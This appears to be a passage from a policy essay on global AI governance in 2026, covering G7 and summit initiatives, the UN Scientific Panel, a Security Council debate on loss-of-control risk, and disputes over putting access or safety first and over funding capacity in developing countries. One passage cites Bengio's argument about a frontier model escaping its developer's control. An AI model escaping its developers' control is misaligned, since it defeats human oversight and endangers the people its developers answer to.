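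Smaller groups can be quicker and more specific. On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway published an appeal, backed by 22 leaders, for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a possible international institution. The appeal goes well beyond the Geneva summary, but only leaders who already agreed signed it. Small groups can also lose interest in their own work. When the G7 met at Évian in June, the leaders had lunch with the heads of major AI companies, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for developers to report how they manage risk.

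The summits still have more technical expertise than the UN. At Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries and the European Union, and several of these institutes employ people who test models. The UN has no comparable laboratory. But its Scientific Panel, whose members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates, has moved faster than the diplomats. It published an account of the Hugging Face attack within about two months. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicize the evidence. Their choice protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree, but it leaves the slower-moving diplomats to decide what to do.

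The Security Council is a small UN body whose decisions can be binding. France, as Council president, held the September meeting, the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify compliance. Amodei's approach looks more achievable, since governments could accept such a ban without slowing their own AI industries. The United States could veto either proposal in the Council.

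Another argument for a single forum is the number of AI meetings on the 2027 calendar, which large foreign ministries can staff but many of the countries with the least say in AI governance so far cannot. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on May 3–4, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit on June 21–22. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to seek one set of global AI standards, and Japan also wants to host a summit.

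### Access first or safety first

The co-chairs' consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most of the others ranked safety first.

Speeches at the Assembly in September help explain why. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Nigeria's vice president, reading his president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. South Africa and the Congo connected their demands to the minerals they supply, which give them some bargaining power.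 The speakers disagreed on regulation. Mottley wanted rules that every state had helped to write, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance.

The best argument for putting access first is that a country without engineers or competent regulators cannot check whether a model is safe, so building capacity is partly a safety measure. The Scientific Panel similarly holds that the divide comes from who can influence AI's development as well as who can use it. Bengio's argument at the Security Council counts against putting access first. He said that individual countries cannot contain the risks from frontier AI, and training more regulators in Dhaka or Kinshasa would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control in California.

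Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations, but they have been slow to pay for it. In February 2026, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Its target was $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The Advisory Body had found that 118 countries were in none of the initiatives it counted. Split equally among them, the fund would give each about $25 million, enough for training and some shared computing but not for building advanced models. Neither his speech nor UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* names a contributor. He promoted the fund again in Geneva in July, and in late September Jahangir and Hendrix were still describing a capacity-building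 fund as "proposed." No pledge to it has come to light. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for financing and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made.

Some civil society groups think the main problem is the power of large technology companies, not the choice between access and safety. Bot Populi published a critique of the Compact in 2024, while governments were still negotiating the text. Its contributors objected that the draft relied on private investment to close the gap and left trade and intellectual property rules unchanged. They wanted public money instead, possibly from a tax on digital platforms. They cited 2023 figures showing that only 5% of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage, while another 38% had coverage but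 did not use it. In their view, this shows that building networks does not help people who cannot afford to use them. They also pointed to a Meta translation model that covered 54 African languages. They wrote that local developers did better in several of those languages, but that Meta's announcement drove investors away from local firms. If they are right about that, wider access to foreign models can weaken the local capacity that governments say they want.

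Aneja and Gupta made a similar complaint about Geneva two years later. They thought speakers there treated more access as good in itself and rarely said which companies or governments were responsible for particular harms. Their criticism applies to the co-chairs' four points, none of which places a duty on a company.

Guterres went further on November 24, 2026, in a Security Council debate on conflict and new technology. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with credible and independent oversight, and said companies should answer for AI as makers of aircraft and medicines do for their products. In the same debate, Fu Cong called for unity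 and cooperation between states, Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported.

Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to persuade governments to take up these proposals. Guterres named the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as the places to start. The panel's mandate runs until February 2029, but the Dialogue has only a two-day meeting left, in New York next May, unless member states renew it.
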